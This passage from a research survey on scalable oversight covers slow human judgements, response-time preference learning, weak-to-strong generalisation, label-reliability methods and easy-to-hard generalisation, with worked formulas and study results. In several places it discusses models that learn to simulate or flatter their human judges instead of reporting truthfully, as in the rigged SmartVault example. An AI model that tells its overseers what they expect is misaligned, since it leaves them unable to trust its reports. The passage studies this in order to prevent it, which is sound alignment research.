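| Matrix factorisation | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Pooled regression | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
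| Predict the true answer with certainty | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 |

With few slow labels, the best methods beat a constant answer of 50 per cent by about 7 per cent on political statements and 19 per cent on Fermi questions. The pooled regression did about as well as any other method although it ignored the question's wording and the person's identity, so the more elaborate methods evidently learned little from either.

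The last row matters most for honesty. A method that gave the true answer to every question with certainty scored far worse than one that always answered 50 per cent, because the score measured agreement with people, who were often unsure or wrong. This kind of training is designed to reward simulating a human judge, so it helps only to the extent that the judge would be right after enough time.

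The experiment also didn't test the most ambitious part of the idea, which is predicting the verdicts people would reach with more time than anyone in the training data had, such as a day. The algorithms predicted verdicts at the longest time limit, and the training data already contained verdicts at that limit. The pilot came somewhat closer, since it treated the correct answers as the slowest judgements and the task was to predict them from quicker ones, but its training data also included some of the correct answers. For the same number of human hours, a mixture of quick and slower judgements produced better predictions in the pilot than a collection of mostly the quickest.

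### Why the project disappointed

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was probably not a good test of the idea. Slow judgements were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they had hoped. People could stop early, so a "slow" judgement might have taken 30 seconds, and in the pilot few participants used all their time. They recommended tasks that need more research and in which each bit of extra work slightly improves the answer.

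They also had trouble telling skilled judges from lucky ones. Half of the Fermi volunteers had answered five questions or fewer, and the data were consistent with the best two-thirds all being equally skilled. Collaborative filtering needs stable differences between people to learn from. The answers also carried little information, because people were nearly certain on easy questions and gave answers near 50 per cent on hard ones.

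Finally, fewer than 2,500 questions per task were too few for the algorithms to learn which kinds of question people find hard. The language models the team tried overfitted, meaning they memorised the small dataset instead of learning a general pattern. This obstacle has probably shrunk the most since 2018, because current models start with a great deal of information about both the subject matter and the people answering. But better models would not fix the weak contrast between fast and slow judgements, and a model that predicts people well can also simulate them better.

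The project, which the research organisation Ought ran with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had a more modest aim that still seems reasonable. According to Ought's page *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a trustworthy model should recognise when a situation is unfamiliar and then act cautiously or ask a person for guidance. A model could do this without predicting every slow judgement correctly, as long as it could identify which of its predictions were unreliable.

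### Speed as a sign of strength

Evans and colleagues set the time limits. Other researchers let people choose at their own pace, record how long they take, and treat a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference. An ordinary comparison records which answer a judge preferred, but not by how much.

The usual theory comes from psychology and is called the drift-diffusion model. Evidence in the judge's mind starts at zero and wanders at random, while also drifting towards the option the judge prefers. When it reaches a threshold at +a, the judge chooses A, and when it reaches −a, the judge chooses B. Let r be the judge's reward for A minus the reward for B, which sets the speed of the drift. Then:

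- probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ar))
- mean decision time = a × tanh(ar) / r, or a² if r is zero

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. With a = ½, the first formula is the one developers already use to fit reward models, so the theory keeps the standard account of choices and adds a prediction about time. With a = 1 and time in arbitrary units, the formulas give:

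| Strength of preference, r | Chance of choosing A | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Doubling the strength of preference from 2 to 4 barely changes the choices, and at 4 it would take about 3,000 comparisons to see a single choice of B. But the mean time falls by half. If each choice of A counts as +1 and each choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals r/a. For the third row, that is 0.964 / 0.482 = 2.

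*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) turned this identity into a training method. Developers usually have only one response to each pair of answers, so they must estimate the mean time t, and any error in t distorts the estimate of r. To reduce this distortion, the method minimises the average of (Y − r₀(T − t) − rt)², where Y is the choice, T is the recorded time and r₀ is a rough first estimate of r. If r₀ and r are both correct, t cancels out, so small errors in t do little harm. Sawarni and colleagues proved that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the error of a method that uses only choices grows exponentially with the strength of preferences, while the error of their method grows much more slowly.

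In experiments, the method beat choice-only training on artificial data and on a dataset of about 500,000 examples of AI-generated images. But the response times all came from a simulation that used the same drift-diffusion model the method assumes. The experiments confirm that the mathematics works when people behave as the theory predicts, but they did not test whether people do.

Response times can also help recover a group's average preference when choices alone are misleading. Suppose that 75 per cent of people mildly prefer A, with r = 0.5, and the other 25 per cent strongly prefer B, with r = −2. With a = 1, about 55 per cent of choices favour A, although the average preference is −0.125, in favour of B. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) proved that choices and times together can recover the true average, even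 if every judge is anonymous and makes only one choice. Their method multiplies each choice by a weight that depends on its time. For very quick choices the weight is roughly a/t − 1/a, where t is now the time of that single choice, so a very quick choice counts for much more than a slow one. The threshold a must be the same for everyone, but it need not be known, because the method estimates it from the quickest responses.

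Echenique and colleagues tested the method on real response times from 98 people who chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. They compared its estimate with an average of preferences fitted separately to each person. With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity (where 1 means the two point in the same direction) was about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 using choices alone. The improvement was consistent but small, and the problem had only two features, the size of the reward and the delay. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also finds that response times help, in this case for a model that must infer a new person's preferences from examples in its prompt. It proves that choices alone are not always enough for this, and that adding response times overcomes the limitation.

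### When real response times did not help

Comparing long texts takes more than a moment's decision. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) accepted that decision time also depends on the person's speed and the task's complexity, and tried to use it without assuming a formula relating time to strength of preference. If one judge takes 1.2 seconds over one comparison and 2.3 seconds over another, their method trains the reward model to put a larger gap in reward between the two texts in the first comparison. It does not specify how much larger the gap should be or compare one judge's times with another's.

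On simulated data, this method needed 61 to 83 per cent as many examples to match training on choices alone. Another method, which assumed a fixed formula linking decision time to strength of preference, did worse than training on choices alone because the simulated judges worked at different speeds.

Kaufmann and colleagues then tried real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared responses from language models, and found them useless as a measure of preference strength. The workers had also rated the responses in several categories and explained their choices, which may have obscured the time they spent deciding. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair worked better and raised the score on a separate test of reward models by 3 percentage points. But agreement, like majority voting, cannot reveal a mistake that all the judges share.

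For preferences between long AI-generated texts, the evidence for using response time comes from theory and simulation, and the one test on real response times had poor results. Datasets with a simpler procedure might give better results. Developers could test this with little effort, since response times are easy to record.

### Quick, confident and wrong

Even a perfect measure of preference strength would not show whether the judge is right. On a factual question, r represents how strongly the judge thinks the evidence favours one answer. If a thief has rigged the SmartVault's camera, people who watch the footage will answer "safe" almost immediately. A method that infers preference strength from speed would treat their answer as one of the clearest labels in the dataset.

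In the drift-diffusion model, a more cautious judge has a higher threshold, a, and so thinks for longer. If r = 0.5 in favour of the correct answer, raising a from 1 to 2 to 4 increases the chance of a correct verdict from 73 to 88 to 98 per cent, while the mean time rises from 0.9 to 3.0 to 7.7. If the evidence misleads the judge, so that r = −0.5, the same increases in a reduce the chance of a correct verdict from 27 to 12 to 2 per cent. More time therefore makes the judge more likely to follow the initial lean, whether or not it is correct. Real deliberation can do better because research turns up new facts. In Evans's pilot, between 5 and 13 per cent of verdicts crossed the 50 per cent line in each later period. A model with a constant drift cannot represent research that reverses the lean, so it suits brief choices better than five days of investigation.

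Decision time also doesn't show which individual labels to trust. Under the theory, once r and a are fixed, choice and time are independent, so a judge's quick answers to a given question are right exactly as often as the slow ones. Across different questions, a slow answer may mean that the options are close, but it may equally mean that the judge is careful, distracted or still reading. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and still accepted more of the wrong ones.

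Fixed time limits avoid some of this confusion, because the same person answers the same question at each limit. In the pilot, though, people judging political statements became much more confident with time but only somewhat more accurate, and their squared error, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, tended to rise. Even the most accurate fifth of participants stopped improving after about 200 seconds. On Fermi questions, squared error tended to fall, mainly among the more accurate participants. Extrapolating the political verdicts to a week might therefore make them more confident without making them much more accurate, and a verdict that has stopped changing may still be wrong.

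### A slower simulated human

Even if longer thought always helped and a model extrapolated it perfectly, the result would still be a prediction of what a person would conclude. A commenter and several respondents discussed this objection in 2022 in the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the post announcing the Alignment Research Center's contest.

The commenter noted that people differ in what they know and in how much information they can process. Developers could train a model on many people's judgements, each labelled with the judge's abilities, such as how many images per second the person can take in. The model might learn that people misjudge the vault because they lack information or processing power. Developers would then enter the AI's own abilities and ask what a person with those abilities would say. Time spent thinking could be another of the labelled abilities.

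One reply compared this to "turning reflection up to 11" and gave a counterexample in which the model answers using the understanding of the most knowledgeable human in the world, which could still lack something the vault's predictor has inferred. To go beyond human ability, the commenter suggested that developers include specialised algorithms that solve problems no person can solve, as long as people can check the solutions. The commenter also suggested hiding some cameras from a very accurate predictor and using the hidden footage to grade it.

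The more general reply was that a model could reason from everything anyone could come to understand by combining all of these techniques, and nothing more. The predictor came from a different training process and may know something outside that understanding. By assumption, the developers could not have built any example that would distinguish this model from an honest reporter. Extra thinking time has the same limit, because a person who studies the rigged footage for a year still has no other evidence.

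This is a worst-case argument, and slow judgements are still useful. They can supply the corrected labels that Christiano's three-step proposal needs. Many practical questions also have answers that a person would find in an afternoon, and the argument applies only to the rest.

Another participant proposed making simulation harder to learn. Developers would train the model against a weak judge, H₁, penalise it if it learned to simulate that judge, and repeat with stronger judges up to H₁₀₀. A respondent expected the model to imitate each judge in turn, then to anticipate later judges, and finally to settle on simulating H₁₀₀, which fits all the data as well as honesty does. The proposer suggested making the judge unpredictable by rewarding agreement with a random committee of 50 experts from a pool of 100. There are about 10²⁹ such committees, too many to simulate one by one. The proposer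 conceded that this could fail in the worst case. They hoped to prove that training would be extremely unlikely to produce a simulator of the full pool, but such a proof would help only where the experts disagree.

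## Can labels of known reliability teach a model more than its judges know?

When experts disagree, at least one is wrong. A developer who knows which experts are usually right can give their labels more weight in training, discard doubtful labels, or buy a few expensive labels to correct many cheap ones.

If judges err independently, the vote of a judge who is right with probability p on a yes-or-no question should have a weight proportional to log(p / (1 − p)). That weight is 2.20 for a judge who is right 90 per cent of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60 per cent of the time, so the better judge outvotes five of the weaker ones but not six. But if all six learned the same mistake from the same textbook, together they should count as only one judge.

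### Random and systematic errors

Majority voting shows how much this matters. Suppose two groups of people each answer 70 per cent of questions correctly. In the first group, each person has an independent 70 per cent chance of getting any question right. In the second, each person has a 90 per cent chance on three-quarters of the questions, which are straightforward, and a 10 per cent chance on the rest, which contain a trap.

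| Voters | Majority correct, random errors | Majority correct, shared trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 75% |
| 25 | 98% | 75% |

With 25 voters, the second group gets almost every straightforward question right and almost every trap question wrong. Voting lowers accuracy on the trap questions, which a single voter would have answered correctly a tenth of the time.

A neural network pools labels in a similar way, because it tends to treat similar inputs alike. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. Only about 11 labels in 101 were correct, barely more than chance, yet the best network still recognised 91 per cent of new digits. The random labels favoured no particular digit, so their effects roughly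 cancelled out and left the small excess of correct labels. Noise increased the amount of data required, however. To reach 90 per cent accuracy, the network needed 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random ones for each, and 10,000 when there were fifty.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that certain networks trained on partly wrong labels approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow. The proof assumes that errors are spread evenly among the wrong categories and that fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong, where K is the number of categories. For ten digits the limit is 90 per cent, the point at which the correct digit is no more common as a label than any other.

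Rolnick and colleagues also biased the errors towards particular wrong digits. The networks still did well until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one. But the errors in these experiments never depended on the individual image, whereas people's errors depend on the case they are judging. When the same trick fools every judge, as in the SmartVault, the wrong label is the most common one, and more data will only reinforce it. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to the harm. *SIMIT* (2026) similarly argues that, for models that process images and text, training on wrong labels for questions the model already gets wrong reinforces its mistakes.

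### A weak model teaches a strong one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a capable model would copy the errors of a less capable judge. They used a small language model as the judge instead of a person, so that the judge would be clearly less capable than the model. They trained this weak supervisor on half of a dataset with correct answers and had it label the other half. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the best performance they could expect from it.

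Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the large model trained on correct answers. A student scores 0 if it only matches its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. In one experiment on recognising photographs, the supervisor was right 56.6 per cent of the time, the student 64.2 per cent and the ceiling model 74.9 per cent. The student therefore scored (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) ≈ 0.42, meaning it recovered about 42 per cent of the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling.

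The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles and the human preference data behind ChatGPT. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors. Burns and colleagues had hoped for this because a large model has already learned a great deal from text, so the labels may only need to indicate which of its abilities to use. On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. In chess, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40 per cent of it when student and supervisor were close in size.

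On the preference data, students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20. The team raised this to between 30 and 40 per cent by first training the student to continue the conversations, ignoring the ratings, and then stopping the main training at the best point. But they needed the correct answers to find that point, so a developer without those answers could not do the same.

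### Discouraging the student from copying

Stopping early helped because students were learning their supervisors' mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this with a "confidence loss", which trains the student towards a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own current opinion:

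target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's verdict

The method rounds the student's prediction to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 20 per cent chance of being true, but the student's prediction rounds to 1, or "true". With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so training reinforces the student's prediction despite the label. The team increased α gradually from zero during the first fifth of training, so the student first learned the task from the labels.

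With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. For smaller students the method did slightly worse than ordinary training, probably because it reinforced their own predictions, which were less reliable.

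The method favours whatever the student already tends to answer, which could equally be a prediction of the judge's verdict. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's verdict trivial to predict by adding it to the end of every question. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20 per cent on the original tasks to 0.2 per cent with ordinary training, and from about 80 per cent to 4.6 per cent with the confidence loss. A simpler test compared two sets of equally accurate labels. The student improved substantially on its labels when their errors were random, but hardly at all when it could easily reproduce the errors.

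This matters because future models will probably predict people much better than these students predicted small language models. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which is encouraging, but the larger students may have been unfamiliar with a small model's particular mistakes. Ansh proposed adding noise to the labels to make simulation harder. When Burns and colleagues tried this with their weak labels, students reproduced the labels less closely, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate.

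### A few expensive labels among many cheap ones

Burns and colleagues gave the student only weak labels, whereas a real developer could usually afford some good ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, asked how to divide a fixed budget. They priced a correct label at one notional dollar and a label from a small model at ten cents, then trained a larger model on the cheap labels first and the correct ones second. These are the best average results on three sets of yes-or-no questions:

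| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

A very small budget is best spent entirely on cheap labels, because it would buy too few correct ones to teach the task. With plenty of money, there is no reason to accept errors. For budgets in between, it is best to buy both, because the cheap labels teach the model roughly what the task is and the correct ones then refine what it has learned. At $257, making 90 per cent of the labels cheap means buying roughly 1,200 cheap labels and 135 correct ones, so about half the money still goes on correct labels.

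Mallen and Belrose also tried buying correct labels only for the questions on which the model was least certain after the first stage. At $257, this raised accuracy from 77 to 79 per cent, which is within the margin of error. Putting two example questions in the prompt helped more, raising accuracy by up to 5 percentage points at a given budget. A version of the confidence loss did not help, which matches Burns and colleagues' results for smaller models. Larger models needed fewer correct labels. About 1,000 did not reliably elicit the knowledge of a model with 8 billion parameters, but 256 elicited most of the knowledge of one with 70 billion.

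Correct labels are most useful for teaching a model honesty when they cover questions that the cheap judge predictably gets wrong, as in Christiano's three-step proposal. Mallen and Belrose did not select labels this way, and their tests could not measure accuracy above 99 per cent, where rare systematic errors would matter most.

### Learning which labels to trust

If correct labels are unavailable for a task, a developer can try to predict which of the available labels are right. An obvious method is to keep only the labels in which the judge is most confident. Burns and colleagues found that this helped when about 60 per cent of all labels were correct, but stopped helping at around 70 to 80 per cent.

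Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, looked inside the weak supervisor instead. They trained a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activity as it finished answering, whether the answer was correct. This required a set of questions with known answers, but these could come from a different test in the same format. They then kept only the labels with the highest predicted reliability. In one comparison, the supervisor averaged 43.1 per cent on five multiple-choice tests, and the student started at 73.8 per cent:

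| Labels used to train the student | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random selection of weak labels | 74.7% |
| Weak labels with the highest confidence | 75.1% |
| Weak labels with the highest predicted reliability | 80.9% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% |

Training on the filtered labels worked as well as training on correct ones in five of eight combinations of supervisor and student, and better in one. The predictions became less accurate when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. The method also cannot be applied directly to human judges, because developers cannot read their internal activity. Developers would have to rely on outward signs such as decision time, which was a poor guide in the experiments of Kaufmann and colleagues.

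Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used this problem to test whether AI can do safety research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* reports that Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences and recovered at most 23 per cent of the gap. Nine Claude agents, which worked in parallel for five days and cost about $18,000, recovered 97 per cent.

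Several of the agents' methods estimated the reliability of each label. One, which recovered 78 per cent, learned when the supervisor tended to be wrong and used Bayes' rule to combine this with the student's own prediction. Suppose the student gives answer A a 70 per cent chance and the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time on such questions, the chance of A becomes 0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), or 61 per cent, so the student should keep A. If the supervisor is right 90 per cent of the time, the chance of A falls to 21 per cent.

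The agents could submit predictions for scoring against the correct answers as often as they liked. The final methods did not train on those answers, but the agents used the scores to choose among methods, and a developer would have no such scores for questions nobody can answer. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks, while another worked only on mathematics. Applying the Bayesian method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system improved performance by half a percentage point, too little to distinguish from noise. The researchers suspected that they had not drawn out the model's own opinions well enough.

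Other work from 2026 changes the training. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* uses the change that training produced in a weak model to adjust the strong model's updates, so the strong model never has to match the weak model's answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* gives the model a description of its evaluator during training, including the evaluator's flaws, and replaces it with a description of an ideal evaluator when the model is in use. If the training evaluator systematically favours flattery, for example, the model might learn to associate flattery with that evaluator's description and stop flattering when the description is replaced. For this to work, somebody has to describe the flaws, and the model has to respond sensibly to an evaluator it never encountered in training.

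Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, studied reinforcement learning with few examples, noisy rewards or rewards generated by the model itself. Models that generalised well improved slowly, with their training reward and performance on new problems rising together. Those that quickly reached the maximum reward had mostly memorised. Training a small Llama model on written-out reasoning before reinforcement learning allowed it to generalise in all three settings, where it had previously failed. A developer could therefore treat a very rapid rise in reward as a warning, even without knowing which rewards were wrong.

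### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some judges are reliable about only part of a question. A heart specialist may be unable to diagnose a patient but certain that the problem is not the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) presents a way to use such judgements when no single expert knows the answer.

Each question has K possible answers, and each answer has its own specialist. The developers choose one specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's answer is correct. A "yes" gives them an ordinary label, but for most questions the specialist says "no", which only rules out one option.

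They can still work out how often a model is right. Let A be the model's accuracy and q the share of these questions on which it chooses the option that the specialist ruled out. The model can do this only when it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A. It has then chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that the specialist ruled out that particular one is 1/(K − 1). Therefore:

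- q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)
- A = 1 − (K − 1)q

If a model chooses the ruled-out option on 30 of 300 such questions, each with four options, then q = 0.1 and its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70 per cent.

The derivation assumes that the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. Choosing the specialist at random guarantees this if the specialists answer correctly. If specialists could choose which option to reject, they might pick the obviously wrong ones, which the model also avoids. Suppose the model is right 70 per cent of the time, but specialists rule out its tempting wrong answer only a tenth of the time instead of a third. Then q falls to 0.03, and the estimated accuracy rises to 91 per cent.

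Mistakes by the specialists also distort the estimate. If 5 per cent of the ruled-out options are actually correct, the same model has q = 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.13, and its estimated accuracy falls from 70 to 61 per cent. The formula multiplies any error in q by K − 1, so the same error distorts the estimate more when there are more options.

Ruling out one option also provides less information than giving the answer. Matching the precision of one ordinary label takes 1 + (K − 2)/A labels that each rule out an option, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. That is about four for a model with 70 per cent accuracy on four options, but 71 for a model with 20 per cent accuracy on sixteen. Yin and colleagues therefore combine the estimates from both kinds of label and give more weight to the more precise one.

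On a set of medical exam questions, accuracy estimates for a small GPT-5 model based on 300 ruled-out options averaged 92.7 per cent, the same as its accuracy on the full set. On a broader test, the average was 77 per cent, close to the actual 78, but repeated estimates varied by about 12 percentage points. The estimates also guided an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents, and the resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones on science, mathematics and medical tasks. The search optimised how the agents worked together but did not retrain the underlying models.

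Yin and colleagues generated the ruled-out options from known answers, so their experiments confirm the statistics but do not test real specialists. The method also needs a list of options that includes the correct answer. Such a list may be realistic when engineers can each rule out their own component as the source of a fault, but it is harder to write for an open-ended question.

### Where knowledge of reliability comes from

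All these methods require somebody to know how reliable the labels are, which cannot be worked out from the labels alone. Suppose two judges agree on 80 of 100 questions. Their labels could be the same whether the first judge is right about everything and the second is wrong on the other 20, the reverse is true, or both are wrong on many of the questions where they agree.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved a related result for simple linear models. A weak supervisor's value depends on which of its errors the student learns, so a supervisor with many random errors may be a better teacher than one with a few errors that the student can learn. Unlabelled data is not enough to determine this value, but a limited summary of the correct answers is enough to decide whether the supervisors' combined labels help and how to weight them.

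In practice, developers would learn how reliable the labels are by checking a sample of them. They can check only questions that somebody can answer, so they have to assume that a judge who is reliable on those is reliable on the rest. Checks on ordinary days at the SmartVault would support that assumption, but it is false for the rigged footage.

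## Does training on tasks people can grade carry over to tasks they cannot?

A developer can avoid unreliable labels by training a model only on questions that people answer correctly, then using it on harder ones. Researchers call it easy-to-hard generalisation when the model does well on the harder questions.

Friedl and colleagues' weaker theorem shows that correct labels on easy questions do not guarantee that training will carry over to questions people cannot grade. The approach assumes that a language model has already learned some notion of correctness from its training text, that a few correctly labelled examples are enough to bring it out, and that the same notion applies to harder questions.

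### From school science to college exams

The best-known evidence that training on tasks people can grade carries over to tasks they cannot comes from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They used school science questions, high-school and college questions in science and mathematics, yes-or-no trivia that requires combining several facts, and arithmetic word problems. They measured difficulty in seven ways: school grade, expert rating, the type of thinking required, question length, answer length, the number of reasoning steps, and how much trouble smaller language models had with the question. These measures often differed on which questions were hardest.

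The team then compared three versions of a model on hard questions only. One version had seen easy examples, one had seen hard examples, and one had seen none. They calculated:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

Each term is an accuracy on the hard questions, so a score of 100 per cent means that easy examples worked as well as hard ones. In the main experiments, a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters saw eight or ten examples in its prompt:

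| Questions | Measure of difficulty | Gap recovered | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | School grade | 96% | ±10 points |
| School science | Expert rating | 98% | ±36 |
| School science | Type of thinking | 100% | ±20 |
| Science and mathematics | High school or college | 97% | ±59 |
| Trivia | Number of facts to combine | 72% | ±93 |
| Word problems | Number of steps | 79% | ±60 |

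The estimates are high, but most of the margins are very wide, and the trivia result is compatible with no recovery. The percentages also don't show how large the gap was to begin with. Across all the school science questions, the model answered 86 per cent correctly with no examples and 92 per cent with ten, so recovering the whole gap means gaining only a few points. On word problems, the examples raised accuracy far more, from 5 to 56 per cent.

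Training on easy examples can work better than training on hard ones if the hard ones have more wrong labels. When Hase and colleagues corrupted the labels for the science and mathematics questions, easy examples gave better results on college questions once 10 per cent of the easy labels and 20 per cent of the hard ones were wrong. Such error rates are realistic, given that experts are right at most 72 per cent of the time on one set of graduate-level science questions.

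The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. Examples from eighth-grade science recovered 74 per cent of the gap on college questions, and examples from third grade still recovered 57 per cent. The team cautioned that their results might not extend to problems such as open scientific questions, where even great human effort rarely produces reliable labels. They also could not rule out that some of the test questions were in the model's original training data.

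### An evaluator trained on easier problems

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) therefore expected a model that grades solutions to handle harder problems better than a model that writes solutions. They used competition mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty, with human supervision only for levels 1 to 3. They used this supervision to train a generator, which writes solutions, and evaluators, which score them. Some evaluators scored each step, some the final answer, and some both.

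To answer a new problem, the generator wrote many solutions and the evaluator scored each one. The system then added up the scores of solutions that reached the same answer and chose the answer with the highest total. This did better than a majority vote, and the advantage was larger on harder problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a model with 34 billion parameters solved 52.5 per cent of a test that covered all five levels.

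The team also used the evaluator as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that a smaller model could practise on hard problems without anyone supplying the answers. It ended up solving 34 per cent of the test, slightly more than the 33 per cent of an earlier model trained on all five levels. But most of the improvement was on easy problems:

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
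| Before reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Practice on easy problems, rewarded for correct answers | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| Practice on all problems, with the evaluator's scores | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

The test contained about 260 hard problems, so the rise from 14.9 to 16.0 per cent means about three more were solved. Training on all the problems with another algorithm reduced accuracy on the hard ones to 10.7 per cent. The evaluator was more useful for choosing among finished solutions than for training the generator to write better ones.

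Sun and colleagues found a similar benefit in programming. They trained an evaluator only on introductory exercises, then used it to pick the best of 16 programs for each interview-level problem. This raised the share of these problems that the larger model solved completely from 6 to 10.7 per cent.

### Larger gaps in difficulty

The models in both experiments are several generations old, and researchers have since questioned the result. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated the difficulty of questions in six sets from the answers of thousands of language models. They used a formula from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability 1 / (1 + exp(β − θ)). After finding the difficulties that best fit the answers, they sorted each set into ten equal groups, from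 easiest to hardest. They then fine-tuned seven models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

Training helped most with questions of similar difficulty. The benefit faded as the gap in difficulty grew, and sometimes the model ended up worse than before fine-tuning. On a broad set of exam questions, training on the easiest of ten difficulty groups helped with other easy groups, but performance dropped quickly from the sixth group upwards. Training on the hardest questions did not reliably help with easy ones either. The pattern varied between datasets. On school science questions, training gave almost no benefit whatever the gap in difficulty. On word problems, it helped Qwen models moderately and Llama models little.

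Kordi and colleagues suggested that earlier studies had overestimated generalisation by relying on human ideas of difficulty, which barely match what models find hard. The strongest correlation they found was 0.56, between how hard a model found mathematics problems and how long the answers were. On broad exam questions, the same correlation was −0.28. A set of questions that people consider hard may therefore contain many that a model finds easy, and good results on it would be weak evidence that the model can handle harder material.

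But for scalable oversight, the relevant measure is difficulty for humans, because it determines which questions people can label. It helps the developer if models find many of those questions easy. The two studies also used different baselines. Hase and colleagues compared easy training with hard training, while Kordi and colleagues compared easy training with no extra training, using models that developers had already taught to follow instructions and that therefore had less to gain from examples. In four of the six datasets, each group contained only about 75 to 130 questions, and some of the drop in accuracy may come from fine-tuning on such a narrow set.

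The training method may also explain part of the disagreement. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes models trained on 802 problems about small graphs (networks of points joined by lines). Every training method improved performance on larger graphs except plain fine-tuning, the method Kordi and colleagues used. Reinforcement learning did best, although accuracy still fell as the graphs grew. Transfer to the same problems presented in a different form was harder than transfer to larger graphs. This is a reason for caution, because tasks people cannot grade may differ from gradeable ones in more than size.

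### Looking for truth without labels

Developers can also work without any labels for the task, an approach called unsupervised elicitation. It relies on the same assumption, that the model already distinguishes true statements from false ones, and developers use the logical properties of this distinction to search for it.

Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and three colleagues introduced in 2022, does this inside the network. The researcher writes each statement twice, once followed by "yes, this is true" and once by "no, this is false", and records the network's internal activity at the end of each version. The activity will differ simply because one version ends in "yes" and the other in "no", so the researcher subtracts the average for all the "yes" versions from each of them, and does the same for the "no" versions. Finally, a computer fits a probe, a simple formula that turns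 the remaining activity into a probability that the version is true. If the probe gives the two versions probabilities p and q, training minimises:

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second term rewards confidence, because otherwise the probe could make the first term zero by assigning 0.5 to both every time. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give a total of 0.0025, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.95 give about 1.7.

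Any property that a statement has and its denial lacks can satisfy this formula, not just truth. The property could be agreeing with somebody mentioned in the prompt, or being something a person would believe. A probe could therefore end up detecting a judge's opinion even though no judge supplied a label. The formula also doesn't distinguish "true" from "false", so researchers usually try both readings and report the more accurate one, which requires some known answers.

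### Labels that fit together

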